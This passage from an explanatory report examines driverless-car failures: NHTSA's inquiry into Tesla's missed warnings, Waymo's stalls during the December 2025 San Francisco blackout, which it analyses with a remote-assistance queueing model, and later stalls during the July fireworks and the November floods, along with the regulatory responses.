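NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real hazards. If Tesla raised a threshold to make the ride smoother, that could explain some of the missing alerts. There is no public evidence yet that this happened.

On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA also closed an investigation into the opposite error, unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency ended the investigation because of the low demonstrated hazard. The two decisions suggest that NHTSA currently regards missed warnings as the more serious problem in these cars. They do not establish how many false alarms are acceptable in a safe system, because a car that braked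 at every patch of glare would brake unexpectedly far more often than the cars in that investigation.

Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026, though the company may ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential. In October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as an engineering analysis, the stage after which NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

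## The San Francisco power failure of December 2025: too many requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights failed across about a third of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In less certain cases, a car can send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and it waits for a reply. That evening the replies came too slowly. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of a junction, so that other drivers had to swerve around them.

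On the closed freeways and in fog, much depended on whether the car detected the hazard at all. In the power failure, the cars mostly recognised that the traffic lights were out, but their fallback was weak because it relied on a limited number of people.

### The evening of 20 December

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement issued three days later, Waymo wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. However, the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's side, including records from its fire and emergency departments. The San Francisco Chronicle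 also obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo, and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) carries its story. Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours. |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts returning some cars to their depots because its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5:00 | Requests rise well above the usual volume, and answers slow down. |
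| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. |
| 5:32 | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car blocks one of the later units. |
| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine. |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports of stalled cars to the city reach their peak. |
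| 8:24 | The co-chief executive tells Lurie that "all locations are clear". |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car stands still for two minutes or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that the count may include ordinary waits in congested traffic. At two minutes or more each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours.

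In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the rest, up to 64 cars by the city's estimate. The 96% figure is only partly reassuring because Waymo did not say how long the stops lasted. A car that blocked a street for half an hour before driving away would count the same as one that waited two minutes.

Waymo at first withheld even these totals. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative cited trade secrets at a CPUC conference on 9 January. The company disclosed the totals three weeks later but still claims confidentiality for its regular stoppage reports to the commission. Its account of the outage also omits three numbers that would show how close the system normally runs to its limit: how often cars requested help, how many people were answering and how long the cars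 waited.

### Blocked responders and a second queue

The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these numbers an undercount because its staff were busy keeping services running.

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At the Grant Avenue fire, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car then blocked another. As soon as the crews set out, the city had messaged driverless-car companies to avoid the area. Twenty-one minutes later, a dispatcher who had called Waymo to get the car removed was still on hold.

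Waymo's telephone line for this purpose also had a queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The outage that stranded the cars also made it more important to keep the streets clear, because it increased 911 calls by about 40% over an average day and calls for the fire department by 58%.

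Waymo told the commission it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city counts at least four such incidents. The city's filing does not report whether the delays harmed any patients. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) later analyzed data from the federal safety regulator and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars caused no injuries. That finding is relevant to crashes, but the data would probably not include an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car.

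### A queue of 800 cars

A simple model with invented numbers shows how staff who normally have plenty of spare time can fall far behind. Suppose a fleet has $N = 800$ cars and $c = 10$ remote workers, and each request takes $S = 0.5$ minutes to answer. The ten workers can then answer 20 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day, each car drives for an average of four hours between requests, and different cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked lorry or a fallen branch. The fleet makes about 3.3 requests a minute, which keeps fewer than two workers busy. By the standard formula for queues with random arrivals, only about one request in 100,000 has to wait.

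A power failure gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at the same time. If requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, every worker is busy, and the fleet needs $NS/c$ minutes to get through one round of requests. Each car drives for $Z$ minutes of that round and stands still for the rest:

$$T = \frac{NS}{c} - Z$$

Here $NS/c$ is 40 minutes. If cars drive for 20 minutes between requests, they then stand for another 20.

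| Driving time between requests | Workload, as a share of staff capacity | Standing time per request | Cars standing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 17% | 30 seconds | 2 |
| 1 hour | 67% | 32 seconds | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 133% | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 20 minutes | 200% | 20 minutes | 400 |

The first fourfold increase in requests has almost no effect on waiting time, but the next doubling raises it from half a minute to ten minutes. A company that watched only its waiting times would get little warning, because they stay short until the staff are nearly at capacity. The backlog also builds quickly. In the last row, about 250 cars would be standing after 20 minutes.

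Conditions on the actual evening were probably milder than those in that row, which would produce 1,200 long stops an hour. But the model fits the order of events, in which the cars kept operating for several hours and then stalled in large numbers within about an hour.

It may also explain why most reports came in after Waymo had suspended the service. Cancelling rides doesn't take a car off the street, and a car that drives back to its depot may have to cross more dark signals and request help again at each one. Parking the cars nearby reduces the number of requests faster. Waymo did both, first having cars pull over and then returning them to depots in waves.

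The model assumes that every request reaches the staff, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A Waymo spokesperson, in an email that LightSource reposted, partly blamed the delays on the outage's effect on "local connectivity". It is unclear how much of the waiting came from lost connections, but extra staff could not have shortened that part of it.

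### When a car should stop and ask

A request for help is an alarm with a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how long the answer takes. Suppose that a car would make a mistake with probability $p$ if it crossed without asking, that the mistake would do harm $H$, and that each minute of standing at the junction does harm $w$. If remote staff always answer correctly, asking is worthwhile when

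$$pH > wT$$

In an invented example, one bad crossing does as much harm as blocking a junction for 1,000 minutes. If an answer takes half a minute, the car should ask for help whenever $p$ exceeds 0.05%. If it takes 20 minutes, the car should ask only when $p$ exceeds 2%, so a threshold set for the half-minute wait of an ordinary Saturday would be 40 times too low. Waymo wrote that it had established its confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, when it presumably had far fewer cars.

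In principle, a car could receive the current waiting time and adjust its threshold. This would shorten the queue, but it would also make the whole fleet take more risks when the streets are most chaotic. Pulling over while waiting is better wherever there is space, because it lowers $w$ without accepting more mistakes. A car can't pull over once it is in the middle of a junction, so it needs to decide before it enters.

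### Telling the cars about the outage

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context about dark signals there, so they request help less often and, in Waymo's words, "navigate more decisively". Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company reported in January that both changes were in place.

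In the model, cutting requests in the last row to a third would reduce the standing time from 20 minutes to 32 seconds, as in the second row. To get the same result without changing the cars, the company would need about 30 workers instead of ten. Fewer than two of them would be busy on an ordinary day, so an operator would rather change the software.

The risk is that the cars lose a check at junctions where they are unsure. If cars had asked for help at 700 of the 7,000 crossings and staff had corrected them 1% of those times (both the 700 and the 1% are invented), removing the check would cause seven bad crossings in one day. The 7,000 successful crossings are weak evidence that the number would be lower, because Waymo does not separate the crossings that staff confirmed from those that the cars made alone. A high success rate at easy junctions doesn't show how the cars would do at the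 doubtful ones, where the update matters most.

A blackout marker can also be wrong for one junction. Power may have returned on that block, or a police officer may be directing traffic, as officers had to do that Saturday. A car expecting a four-way stop would then need to recognise that the four-way stop rule doesn't apply. Waymo's second recall in November 2026 followed a collision after a car lost sight of an officer's signal to stop. Because the marker covers a whole region, a misleading one would affect all the cars there at once, as the requests for help did.

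### Criticism from Koopman and Cummings

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, called the stalls an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He meant that Waymo had failed to handle a surge of cars needing help, not that the driving software was fundamentally unable to cope. In an article in the Cyprus Mail, he argued that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

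Missy Cummings directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the US road safety regulator. In the same article, she called for the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure that companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman both want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. The queue calculation supports this, since doubling the fleet to 1,600 cars with the same ten workers would lengthen each round of requests from 40 minutes to 80. If the staff doubled too, the wait would stay the same, but twice as many cars would be standing in the street.

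Waymo answered that its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already made improvements. It told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rulemaking should address. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, also defended the company, arguing that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check.

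Waymo's success rate may well be accurate, but it is the wrong measure here because it doesn't show whether failures happen together. If 1% of crossings fail, each failure is a nuisance when they are scattered over a year, but they can close the routes that ambulances use if they all happen in one district on one evening. Riggs's proposal would have prevented much of the queue, though its safety is hard to judge without knowing how often remote staff told a car to wait.

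In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) both said they were looking into the stalls. Neither appears to have published a formal finding on what went wrong. CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state in August 2026. Their *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the outage and warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled the objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for road safety.

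Staff had asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions. They found its answer "responsive", which means only that Waymo answered the question and does not establish that the procedures would work in another blackout.

San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans, drills with local agencies, and data on the number, length and location of stops. When the commission allowed Waymo to start commercial service in 2023, SFMTA objected that the commission had not required any reports on cars obstructing the street. The commission now defines and collects such data, but the city cannot see the details while Waymo's confidentiality claims stand.

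### Fireworks in July

Waymo cars got stuck in a different kind of jam on 4 July 2026, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens were stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen. Some were stuck for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion".

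Many people nearby lost phone service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without communications can't get help. He also estimated that Waymo has only "a few dozen" remote assistants, too few if 100 cars get stuck together. Waymo had told Senator Ed Markey in February that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time. But more assistants would have helped little in the Presidio, where the roads were full and cars had nowhere to go even if an assistant answered promptly. Keeping most of the fleet out of the area before the crowds left would probably have been more useful. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Lurie contacted the state about what could be done.

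The Chinese company Baidu has had this problem too. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions that at least a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in one city in April 2026.

### Floods in November

On 18 November 2026, San Francisco had more rain than on any 18 November since 1918. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but at least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes two that blocked traffic, one at a junction beside a city park. Waymo suspended the service around 11 a.m.

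One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and remote staff needed half an hour to get it into the right-hand lane. In the queue model, every request takes half a minute, but a worker who has to judge the depth of water through a camera may take much longer. If 5% of requests took half an hour and the rest half a minute, the average would rise to about two minutes, and the same staff could answer only a quarter as many requests.

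The San Antonio car in April had slowed down but driven on into deep water, whereas at least some of the San Francisco cars stopped. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) suggests that Waymo now prefers its cars to stop when in doubt, though the company has not confirmed this. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) leaves open whether the cars were "unable (or unwilling)" to cross the water. Stopping is safer for the passenger than driving into a flooded creek, but a car that stops in a junction shifts some of the risk to other people, including anyone waiting for an ambulance. TuttoTech reports that California will fine driverless taxis that obstruct emergency vehicles from 2028, so the operator would bear some of the consequences.

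When forecasters predicted more storms, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service in advance, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, after several days of talks with Mayor Lurie. It said it wanted to keep routes clear for first responders. The year before, Lurie had been texting the company about individual cars and did not learn that the service had stopped until more than two hours later.

Withdrawing the whole fleet reduces operational coverage to zero while it lasts, but it leaves no cars on the street to request help. It also requires a forecast, and a substation fire comes without warning, as does the earthquake that Koopman and the city worry about most.
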